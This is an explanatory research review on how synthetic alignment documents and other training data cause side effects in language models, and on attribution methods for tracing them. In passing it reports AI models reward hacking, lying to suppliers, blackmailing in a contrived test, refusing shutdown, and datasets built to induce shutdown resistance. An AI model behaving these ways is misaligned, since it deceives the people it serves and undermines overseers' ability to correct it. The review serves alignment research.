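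After learning to reward hack, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher means more misaligned. The five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to split nine runs into groups of four and five, only the real split gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. The runs with the documents also had a higher average score on each of the ten measures.

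Part of the harm appeared before reinforcement learning, when training on the documents alone increased misbehaviour in the monitoring test but not in the others. Jose and Stastny suggest that the model may have a negative view of the belief the documents taught. Mixing in more ordinary text did not remove the increase. The final difference between the groups was still significant without the monitoring test (p = 0.016), so that test alone does not explain the result.

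The documents describe and praise reward hacking, so unsurprisingly they also made the model learn it faster. Nearly every run was reward hacking within 10 to 15 training steps. The extra practice probably didn't cause the extra misalignment, because successful runs in both groups ended up reward hacking almost every time, and misalignment stopped rising once they did.

In the same environment, models trained with inoculation prompting still cheated but were about as aligned as models that never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting also reduced misalignment in the document-trained models, although one version of the prompt was unreliable. Results elsewhere are less consistent. Jose and Stastny cite a replication in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

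Documents could change what the model learned from cheating when they did not have to overturn an association it already had. Jose and Stastny wrote another 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their outcomes. Learning to reward hack did not normally make the model more consequentialist, but it did after the model had trained on these documents. The documents alone did not have this effect, so they had changed what the model learned from the later reward-hacking training.

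Because of this contrast, Jose and Stastny think that documents form new associations more easily than they break old ones. The pretraining data presumably contains far more text linking reward hacking to bad behaviour than the 200 million tokens in the experiment. They also suspect that the documents strengthened this link and that this outweighed any protective effect.

The experiment was limited to one model and one environment, and it trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The main comparison is with models that saw no synthetic documents, so it can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of training on so much machine-written text. A larger or better-designed set of documents might work.

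Even so, the result shows that a developer can't judge documents only by asking the model what it believes. Looking inside the model may not be enough either. Truth probes are classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a statement as true. Earlier work by Anthropic found that standard probes could classify false facts as true after a model was taught them through synthetic documents. The probes made the same mistake when the false facts were merely put in a prompt, so passing this test doesn't show that a belief is deep enough to survive later training.

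### Stating an idea in order to reject it

One document from *Shallow Beliefs* opens with an AI in a boat-racing game that drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. The document describes this as a warning about what can go wrong with machines, and only later presents finding such loopholes as the basis of trustworthy AI. A model trained on the whole document is therefore also trained on the view the document is meant to overturn.

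Negation raises the same difficulty. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that models learn imperfectly from documents containing negations. One possible reason is that models are trained to predict text, and "The AI did not hide its mistake from the developers" shares most of its words with a sentence about an AI that did hide one. Training on either sentence makes the model better at predicting text that mentions AIs, hidden mistakes and developers together.

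Alignment documents contain many such sentences because they often describe an AI considering and rejecting a harmful action. The evidence from toxicity filtering favours keeping the rejected action in the text, but a writer can do that and still state the good action directly, for example by saying that the AI reported its mistake the same afternoon. A useful experiment would compare documents written this way with ones that say only what the AI did not do.

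### Traits from the model that wrote the data

A model trained on another model's text can pick up traits that the text never mentions, an effect called subliminal learning. In one example, a teacher model that prefers a certain animal generates sequences of numbers, and a student model finetuned on those numbers acquires the same preference. In most known examples, the teacher and student started from the same initial parameters.

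One method that Ye and colleagues describe suggests how ordinary text can carry a trait. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the score

$$s(x,y) = \log p(y\mid \text{trait instruction}, x) - \log p(y\mid x),$$

which measures how much more likely the answer becomes when a model is told to have the trait. A single answer may be only slightly more likely and look completely normal. But if a developer keeps the highest-scoring answers and trains on them, many small differences can add up to a large change. Another method deletes every answer that mentions or hints at the trait, and the remaining answers can still pass it on.

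In the Google DeepMind team's June 2026 study, Engels and Nanda found a related problem in more ordinary training data. They report three unwanted traits in Gemini 3 Flash: it sometimes denied that the year was 2026, sometimes blackmailed people in a contrived test, and expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong.

To find the cause, the team finetuned the pretrained Gemini model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, keeping the prompts the same and changing which model wrote the answers. They then looked at small groups of prompts that seemed relevant. For date confusion, they used 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, they used 540 where an answer involved roleplay.

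| Training answers | Date confusion and blackmail |
|---|---|
| All from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Persist |
| All from the original Olmo data | Largely disappear |
| Gemini, with the relevant prompts dropped | Persist |
| Gemini, with Olmo answers on the relevant prompts | Largely disappear |
| Olmo, with Gemini answers on the relevant prompts | Appear |

Dropping the relevant prompts failed because the model could still learn the behaviour from the remaining Gemini answers. Replacing those answers gave it examples of different behaviour. Engels and Nanda aren't sure whether the remaining answers contained mild versions of the traits or suggested a character who would have them.

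Distress, by contrast, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts but depended little on which model wrote the answers. So changing the generator model worked for two of the three traits. Engels and Nanda also doubt that the transfer was subliminal learning in the usual sense, because the two Gemini models had different initial parameters.

These results matter for alignment upsampling because a developer can check every document for bad messages and still pass on a habit of the model that wrote them. Comparing the models trained on Tice and colleagues' two sets of documents would not reveal such a habit, since the same models wrote both sets. It would appear as a change that both trained models share relative to the baseline.

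This might explain why even the documents about bad AIs did no harm on the chat tests in OpenAI's follow-up. Both sets of documents could have passed on habits from the well-behaved model that wrote them. OpenAI instead suggested that the documents made alignment failures more salient. Training two models on documents written from the same outlines, but by a different language model for each, would help to tell these explanations apart.

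### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a side effect of this kind in the previous released model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial AI agents. It found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

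The removal lowered performance in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the next setting down, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787. Opus 4.8 fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals, but Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, found no clear cases of the concerning behaviour it had seen in other recent models. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without the dishonesty.

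Ye and colleagues describe the source of the problem as a business-skills dataset. Anthropic calls it only "training" and mentions it while discussing training environments, so it may have been a set of reinforcement learning tasks. Anthropic doesn't say how it traced the dishonesty to this training or how large the effect was. Marks and colleagues report that the earlier Opus 4.6 had already fixed prices and lied to suppliers in a business simulation, so this training can't be the only reason Claude models behave badly in such simulations.

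### How far this carries over to pretraining

None of these cases involved changing a model's pretraining data. Most concern post-training. *Shallow Beliefs* is the closest to alignment upsampling because it used documents, but it started from a finished assistant.

| Case | Type of training | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, bird names | Finetuning | Example answers |
| Subliminal learning | Finetuning | Numbers, code, reasoning and other answers |
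| Gemini's inherited traits | Supervised finetuning of a pretrained model | Example answers |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably post-training | Not disclosed |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | Document training, then reinforcement learning | Synthetic documents, then programming problems |

The effects are probably weaker in pretraining. In finetuning, the assistant itself gives the strange answers, and often little else in the data contradicts them. A pretraining document is usually about someone else, and the model trains on it along with billions of others. Li, Dai and colleagues' results also suggest a weaker effect, because an article or story looks less like a chat than an example conversation does, and so should influence the model's chat responses less.

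But pretraining also creates the characters and associations that later training uses. The villain stories that Vetter and colleagues found came from web text. The link between reward hacking and misconduct, which Jose and Stastny failed to break, probably did too. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from pretraining and supervised finetuning together, and little from reinforcement learning. Engels and Nanda also found much more distress in a Gemini model than in an Olmo model after both were trained on the Olmo data, which suggests some of the difference existed before finetuning.

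Adding documents during pretraining could therefore produce fewer sudden changes in behaviour but affect more of what the model learns later. It might also work better than it did in *Shallow Beliefs*, because the old associations would not yet be fully formed. To test this directly, researchers could add the same documents to a base model's pretraining or midtraining, give a control model unrelated synthetic text by the same writers, and put both through the same post-training. Once both models had learned to reward hack, the researchers could compare how far the cheating spread to other misconduct.

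## Tracing a side effect to the documents that caused it

Suppose a developer trains a model with added documents about well-behaved AIs, compares it with a matched control, and finds that it has become overconfident about how well AI systems behave. Dropping all the documents would also remove their benefit, so the developer looks for the ones responsible. The surest way to find them is to leave out one document at a time, retrain, and measure again. But Tice and colleagues generated about 7.5 million aligned documents, and at $35,000 a run, testing each one would cost more than $250 billion. Chance differences between runs would also hide the effect of any single document.

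Training-data attribution estimates a document's effect without retraining the model. Most methods start by estimating only how a given behaviour would change if the document had counted slightly more in training.

### The influence formula

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $J(\theta)$ over $N$ documents. If one document $z_m$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the best parameters become

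$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \bigl[J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta)\bigr],$$

where $L(z_m,\theta)$ is the loss on that document. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction, so

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

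$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. If $f(\theta)$ measures the behaviour, the chain rule gives the document's influence on it:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

The negative example gradient, $-\nabla L$, is the direction the parameters would move to fit the document better. The inverse Hessian makes that movement larger in directions where the average loss has low curvature, because moving that way barely worsens the fit to the other documents, and smaller where the curvature is high. The behaviour gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much the behaviour responds to the movement. A positive score means extra weight on the document would strengthen the behaviour.

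Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and its ten training "documents" are numbers that average 5, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ on each number $z$. The best $\theta$ is 5, and $H$ is 1. For a document with the value 16, the gradient is 5 − 16 = −11, so the document's influence on $\theta$ is 11. A second copy adds a weight of 1/10, so the formula predicts that $\theta$ will rise by 1.1. It actually rises by 1, from 5 to 6.

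### Making it work for a language model

The Hessian of a model with 6.9 billion parameters has nearly 50 billion billion entries, so nobody can compute it, let alone invert it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. If these two vary independently, the layer's curvature factors into two much smaller tables:

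$$G_\ell \approx A_{\ell-1} \otimes S_\ell.$$

$A_{\ell-1}$ describes how the inputs vary together, and $S_\ell$ does the same for the output gradients. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table has about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones have about 34 million in total. EK-FAC keeps the directions that this factoring produces but re-measures the curvature along each one from data. It also adds a small constant to every curvature so that nearly flat directions don't produce enormous scores.

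Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters but could search only a fraction of the pretraining text. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top results shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top result was a science-fiction passage in which a computer called Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. This fits the idea that models learn how AIs behave from stories about them, but Grosse and colleagues did not retrain a model without the passage.

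The derivation also assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters, which rarely happens with neural networks. In practice, the score instead approximates what would change if someone adjusted the finished model to fit this document better while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to where they are. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a model during training. This is a serious limitation for studying pretraining documents, because their main effect may be on how the model learns from later data.

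### Cheaper and more direct alternatives

The simplest shortcut replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so a document scores highly if its gradient points in the same direction as the behaviour's gradient. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that this gradient similarity worked almost as well as EK-FAC on finetuning data, and used it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They computed the scores with the open-source library described in *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026).

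*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method that adds back a rough curvature correction and compresses each document's gradient to about 65,000 numbers. The developer computes the compressed gradients once and can reuse them for every later query. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to score all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining corpus.

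Other methods estimate each example's effect by following the training run step by step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked such estimates by leaving single examples out of a training step. Existing formulas assumed a simpler optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) than the one developers use. In the best case for GPT-2, correcting this raised the rank correlation between estimated and real effects from 0.48 to 0.84. For Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation after correction ranged from 0.67 at a low learning rate to 0.28 at a high one.

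Datamodels use real retraining. As *Datamodels* (2022) describes the method, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear formula that predicts a model's output from the subset:

$$f(S') \approx b + \sum_{i \in S'} w_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the estimated effect of example $i$. *DsDm* (2024) points out that this weight does not depend on which other examples are in the subset. Chang and colleagues consider datamodels impractical for language model pretraining because even one run is expensive.

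*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a query based on a single answer often finds documents that share the answer's wording. Its method replaces the answer with a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil", and takes $f$ to be the activity along that direction. For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to examples about oppression, criminality and conspiracy theories.

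A much faster version, the vector filter, measures how strongly each training example activates the direction, without computing gradients. On 1,000 examples it took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. When Kowal and colleagues finetuned a model on only the 5% of a public conversation dataset that this filter ranked safest, the model scored the same on multi-turn conversation as one finetuned on the full dataset (67) and had a lower "evil" score (0.8 against 2.3, on a 100-point scale). But the filter sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples didn't resemble the trait they caused, as with wrong answers to school mathematics problems that made a model act evil.

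Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, combine a model's internal activity with the gradient of that activity. They hid harmful examples in ordinary finetuning data and tried to find them. In three models, at least 98% of their method's top 100 results were planted examples, compared with 43 to 56% for the best competing method. But planted examples stand out from ordinary ones, so finding them is easier than ranking documents that all look alike.

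| Method | Access needed, besides the training text | Main cost | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence | Parameters | A gradient per document for each batch of queries, plus curvature | 52 billion parameters, part of the corpus |
| TrackStar | Parameters, optimiser statistics | One stored gradient per document | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens |
| Gradient similarity | Parameters | One gradient per document | 14 billion parameters, finetuning |
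| Datamodels | Ability to retrain | Many training runs | Small models |
| Concept Influence | Parameters, a direction for the trait | About the same as EK-FAC influence | 8 billion parameters, finetuning |
| Vector filter | Internal activity, a direction for the trait | One pass through each document | 8 billion parameters, finetuning |

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports that EK-FAC took 145 hours on one H100 processor to score a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model. Faster arithmetic made it about 2.5 times quicker. If the time grows in proportion to model size, scoring Tice and colleagues' 5 billion synthetic tokens with their own model would take very roughly 2,000 hours, and scoring the whole pretraining corpus would take a hundred times longer.

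### One query, from side effect to ranking

To trace the overconfidence about AI, the developer first has to express it as a number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. The gap between the log-probabilities of two answers works better than a calibration error over a set of answers, because the calibration error can jump when an answer moves from one confidence bin to another.

Take a published safety test in which AI agents reported their own mistakes in 60% of trials. The developer describes the test to the model and asks how often the agents owned up. The calibrated answer is "about 60%", and the overconfident one is "about 99%". Over $n$ such questions, the measure is

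$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log p_\theta(\text{overconfident}_j \mid x_j) - \log p_\theta(\text{calibrated}_j \mid x_j)\Bigr].$$

Suppose the control model gives the calibrated answers a probability of 0.3 and the overconfident ones 0.1, while the new model does the reverse. Then $f$ is −1.1 for the control and +1.1 for the new model, and the side effect is 2.2.

The developer computes the gradient of $f$ in the new model and multiplies it by the approximate inverse Hessian, which has to be done only once. Most of the computation comes next, when the developer computes each document's gradient, multiplies it by that result, and sorts the documents by score. The highest-scoring documents might include news stories in which every AI confesses immediately, but they might also include documents that simply contain many high percentages. To cancel those out, the developer could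 subtract the same gap for questions about human accountants.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used this kind of gap to study grammar. They compared the probability of a sentence such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" with that of the same sentence ending in "herself". For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the training sentences that directly showed the pattern, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained. Accuracy on held-out sentences fell by a median of 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on the other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points. A developer would want to check in the same way that removing the suspect documents reduces overconfidence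 on held-out questions and doesn't damage other abilities.

The top of the list won't necessarily contain documents that state what the model learned. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a pattern or fact, so they knew which sentences a good method should find. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten results were the right sentences. For another, at most 30% were, and plain keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, at most 35% were right. With one method, two-thirds of the top results for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

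Chang and colleagues found that keyword search was better at finding passages that state a fact, while their own method was better at finding passages that make the model more likely to give that fact as an answer. The influential passages often reinforced a common name or a type of answer without stating the fact. A developer who reads only the top documents and looks for overconfident claims could therefore miss the real cause.

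### Which bad advice does the most harm

Paulo and colleagues tested attribution on emergent misalignment. They finetuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, then asked it 44 unrelated questions, ten times each. Another language model scored the answers. To build the behaviour gradient, they weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question, so that anything the answers had in common cancelled out.

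They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, an existing classifier that detects harmful text. Each result is an average over 12 training runs.

| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | No significant change |
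| Least harmful, by WildGuard | About 47% |

So the influence scores detected differences between bad examples that the classifier largely missed. Their advantage was smaller when the data mixed good and bad advice. On that data, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, better than influence scores did. Filtering with either method could change the misalignment rate, though Paulo and colleagues judged influence the better filter. A classifier needs much less compute and may be good enough when the harmful documents are easy to recognise.

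Removing the worst fifth of the examples still left a badly misaligned model, probably because the examples were redundant. Training on a random 5% of them caused as much misalignment as training on all of them. Even models trained on only the least influential 5% gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for the most influential 5%.

Using other models to choose the examples worked less well. When Paulo and colleagues filtered Olmo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models, the difference between removing the most and least influential examples was usually smaller than with Olmo's own scores. Scores from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. The correlation between different models' scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for careers and education. This weaker agreement is a problem for developers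 who hope to find harmful documents with a small trial model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), however, reports that data influences models consistently across scale.

Paulo and colleagues also could not explain what made an example influential. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have higher influence scores, but choosing examples by those qualities changed misalignment less than choosing them by their scores.

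### Why deleting the top documents can fail

Coalson and colleagues tried to use attribution to make pretraining less toxic. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and ranked the documents by their influence on toxic completions. Then they deleted the highest-ranked documents and trained again from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half cut it by 33%, but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 21%.

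An ordinary toxicity classifier did better than the influence ranking. Replacing the documents it flagged with clean ones cut average toxicity by about 39% in the same model without worsening perplexity. The ranking favoured documents full of common words and punctuation, and it gave a single score to long documents in which only a sentence or two was toxic.

Their improved method, IF-Guide, subtracts each document's influence on harmless completions, which cancels most of the common words. It also scores each token separately. From documents with many high-scoring tokens, it selects those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus. The model still reads them in training, but the loss penalises it for predicting them:

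$$L = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}),$$

where $T$ is the set of selected tokens and $\lambda$ is 1. Across four models with up to a billion parameters, this cut explicit toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, depending on the model and the measure. Implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping, fell by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

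The penalty also made Llama 3.2 1B worse at predicting text. Its perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 51% to 45%. Applying the penalty later, while finetuning an existing model, caused almost no such damage and still cut toxicity by a factor of 3 to 8.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from attribution, because IF-Guide changed both which text the method targets and what training does with it, and penalising a token is a stronger intervention than deleting it. Applying the same penalty to tokens chosen by a classifier that needs little compute would help separate the two effects. Scores from the smallest model worked nearly as well as scores from larger ones. This seems to conflict with Paulo and colleagues' results, but they were ranking examples that were all bad, whereas models of every size probably identify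 the same words as toxic.

Developers should look for the harmful passage in an alignment document before discarding the whole document. If stories about honest AIs cause overconfidence because of a stock closing line about how AIs always admit their mistakes, a developer could rewrite that line and keep the rest. The developer would still need to compare a model trained on the rewritten set with a control.

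### Where the estimates break down

An influence score describes a tiny change in one document's weight. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish three changes that people often treat as the same:

$$\underbrace{f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)}_{\text{removing a document}} \qquad \underbrace{\left.\frac{\partial f(\theta_\epsilon)}{\partial \epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}}_{\text{reweighting it slightly}} \qquad \underbrace{f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)}_{\text{changing the mixture}}$$

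An accurate estimate of one can be wrong for the others. In the example with ten numbers, the formula was nearly right about one extra copy of the number 16. For ten extra copies, it predicts a rise of 11, but the average rises by only 5.5. Alignment upsampling changes the mixture, and the change is large for text about AI.

The scores of individual documents don't sum to the effect of the group either. Two near-identical documents can each score highly, although adding both has about the same effect as adding one, so summing their scores counts the effect twice. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains this problem and proposes an extra term for each pair of documents to correct for the overlap. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 aligned documents from each test question, so their data would contain a lot of overlap. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions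 for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found large errors in the predicted size of group effects, but the predictions still correlated with the real effects, so a developer could use them to decide which kind of document to test first.

Attribution also works best when only a few documents cause the side effect. If every synthetic document carries a faint trace of the model that wrote it, no document will stand out. Engels and Nanda's experiments with Gemini suggest this happens, since dropping the answers most obviously related to an unwanted trait did not eliminate the trait.

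Post-training makes this tracing harder still, because the side effect that matters is the one in the finished assistant, and Grosse and colleagues computed influence only on pretrained models. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) proposes a way to trace influence across training stages, but it checked the accuracy of EK-FAC on a model with under two million parameters.

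Finally, attribution can help explain a side effect only after someone has identified it. Paulo and colleagues had an existing list of questions that reveal emergent misalignment. But the developer who trained a model on outdated bird names would have had no reason to write a query about the number of US states. Finding unknown side effects takes other methods, including forecasts made from the data alone.

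### What a score can show

Matlin and colleagues separate five questions that people tend to conflate when they interpret attribution results. The table applies these questions to the overconfident model.

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence scores for the overconfidence measure | Whether changing those documents in the next run would help |
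| What might explain it? | Reading the top documents and comparing rival explanations, such as confessions and high percentages | Whether the model really depends on the pattern that readers noticed |
| Does the pattern predict new cases? | Correct predictions about documents or models not used to find it | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Does changing the data help? | Retraining with and without the change, and testing other abilities too | Whether the explanation was right, or the fix works elsewhere |
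| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of what changed inside the model | Which data would be best in future |

A ranked list of documents answers only the first question, and only as well as the approximation allows. Paulo and colleagues answered the fourth for their finetuning data by retraining, but made little progress on the second. Coalson and colleagues also have good evidence on the fourth, and some on the fifth from looking inside their models. Matlin and colleagues point out that no one has tested IF-Guide's choice of tokens on a different corpus, or compared it with classifiers that need little compute while counting the compute used to calculate the scores. They don't require developers to answer the questions in order, so a fix can be worth making before anyone understands why it works.

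They would reject their own case for attribution if attribution failed to beat simpler methods at the same total cost. For alignment documents, a strong alternative is to leave out one kind of document at a time. Midtraining used about a tenth of the tokens in Tice and colleagues' runs, so repeating that stage alone would probably cost between $3,000 and $4,000. A developer could drop the news articles, the stories and the research papers in turn, and measure the overconfidence directly each time. Attribution is more likely to be worth its cost when the cause spans those categories, or when documents within one category have opposite effects that cancel out.

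## Predicting side effects before training and testing for them before release

Attribution starts from a side effect that someone has already noticed, but a developer about to train on millions of synthetic documents would rather predict side effects beforehand. Several groups published methods for doing this in 2026, though none appears to have tried them on documents about well-behaved AIs. For now, the methods mainly help a developer decide what to measure when it trains and tests matched models.

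*From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the task as estimating how likely a base model is to show some unintended behaviour after training on a given dataset, without doing the training. Its method turns the dataset into a direction in the model's internal activity, then pushes the model in that direction while asking it a question such as "what's your favorite animal?" This takes little compute, but *Where do LLM values come from* points out that someone has to name the type of behaviour first. The method can therefore test only for behaviours the developer already suspects.

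### Guessing a side effect by reading the data

The simplest method that doesn't require suspecting a particular side effect in advance is to ask a careful reader to predict what the data will do to a model. In 2026, Ye and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well this works. Each of their 6,575 datasets has about 150 questions and answers, and finetuning a small model on it makes one of eight behaviours more common. The behaviours include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, recommending self-harm and talking as if it were the nineteenth century. In one dataset, the questions are about ordinary matters and have nothing to do with distress, but a model finetuned on it apologises over and over when a user criticises it.

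Twenty-five machine learning researchers tried to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets, choosing from the eight behaviours. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, was right in 86%.

Guessing scores so well because many datasets cause several of the eight behaviours, and any of them counted as correct. When only the intended behaviour counted, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for chance. These stricter scores probably measure skill better. About 67% of the datasets made models resist shutdown, so when any caused behaviour counted, someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 67% and beaten the researchers. Most of the model's extra points also came from that answer.

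A developer wouldn't have a list of eight options to choose from, so in a harder test, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset in the collection and suggested up to four side effects of its own. Its best suggestion fully matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for another 37%. For a separate 19%, nothing matched at all. The suggestions are still useful because asking a model to read a sample of documents costs almost nothing compared with training. The developer can then test for each suggested side effect, though most of the suggestions will probably be wrong.

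These percentages may not carry over to alignment upsampling. The datasets are small, synthetic and made for finetuning, and the tests cover only single replies, whereas Tice and colleagues' documents totaled billions of tokens and were mixed into a hundred times as much ordinary text. Encouragingly, 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested, which suggests that the cause is mostly in the data. But among the datasets that no automated reader predicted correctly, only 53% had the same effect on all five.

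The collection also shows that a test for side effects can easily mislead. The team first compared each finetuned model with the original model, but then found that finetuning on ordinary data could also make some of the behaviours more common. For a later release, they finetuned 40 models on random samples of ordinary data and kept only datasets whose effect was more than three standard deviations above the average of those models. When they retrained on 540 of the datasets that had passed, only 66% passed again. Of those, 96% also caused at least one behaviour the team had not aimed for.

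### Which trained values spread to others

Training a model to have one good trait can change its other traits. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. The researchers tried to predict such effects for 66 values taken from Anthropic's constitution.

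They first measured what really happens. They took four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and trained separate copies on each of 49 values, once with preference training and once with supervised finetuning. Then they tested every copy on scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If $a$ is the original model's score on value $v_2$, and $a'$ is its score after training on value $v_1$, the spread from one to the other is

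$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

For example, if training on honesty raises a model's fairness score from 0.40 to 0.55, the spread is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, meaning the training closed a quarter of the gap to a score of 1. If the score falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the spread is −0.10/0.40, or −0.25.

To predict the spread without this training, the researchers had the base model write responses supporting and opposing each value. For each value, they averaged the model's internal activity over each group of responses and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. If two values have similar directions, training on one should strengthen the other.

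The similarity of these directions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured spread. The similarity of the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05, so a developer who guesses from the wording of principles which ones belong together will learn almost nothing. No method based on similarity could score above about 0.89, because value A is exactly as similar to B as B is to A, while the spread from A to B can differ from the spread from B to A.

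A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks, which is enough to decide which values to test first but not to skip testing the rest. For example, a developer planning to write documents in which AIs report their own mistakes could first test the trained model for the values whose directions are most similar and most opposed to that of reporting mistakes. However, Liu and colleagues trained on example responses, so nobody yet knows whether the predictions hold for training on stories and articles.

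The researchers also trained one model on each of 64 sets of six values. The more similar the directions within a set, the better the model kept to its values after they inserted a message that violated those values (a correlation of 0.43). A developer might therefore check whether the principles in an alignment corpus fit together before writing millions of documents about them.

### Goodfire's data debugging

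*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for looking for side effects across a whole dataset without anyone naming them first. The method comes from Goodfire, a company that makes tools for examining models' internals. The researchers tested it mainly on Dolci, the preference dataset that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released with Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs of responses with one in each pair marked as better.

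The method needs the pairs and a model that has not yet trained on them. The researchers run both responses through the model and record which internal features become active. They group features that tend to appear together into concepts, such as refusals or religious texts, and group the pairs by topic. For pair $i$ and concept $m$, let $u_{i,m}$ be the extent to which the concept appears more in the preferred response than in the rejected one. The score for topic $k$ is

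$$\Delta_{k,m}=\text{average of } u_{i,m} \text{ inside topic } k \;-\; \text{average of } u_{i,m} \text{ elsewhere}.$$

Subtracting the second average matters because preferred responses may be longer, and longer responses are more likely to contain almost any concept. A large positive score is a warning that training will strengthen the concept on that topic.

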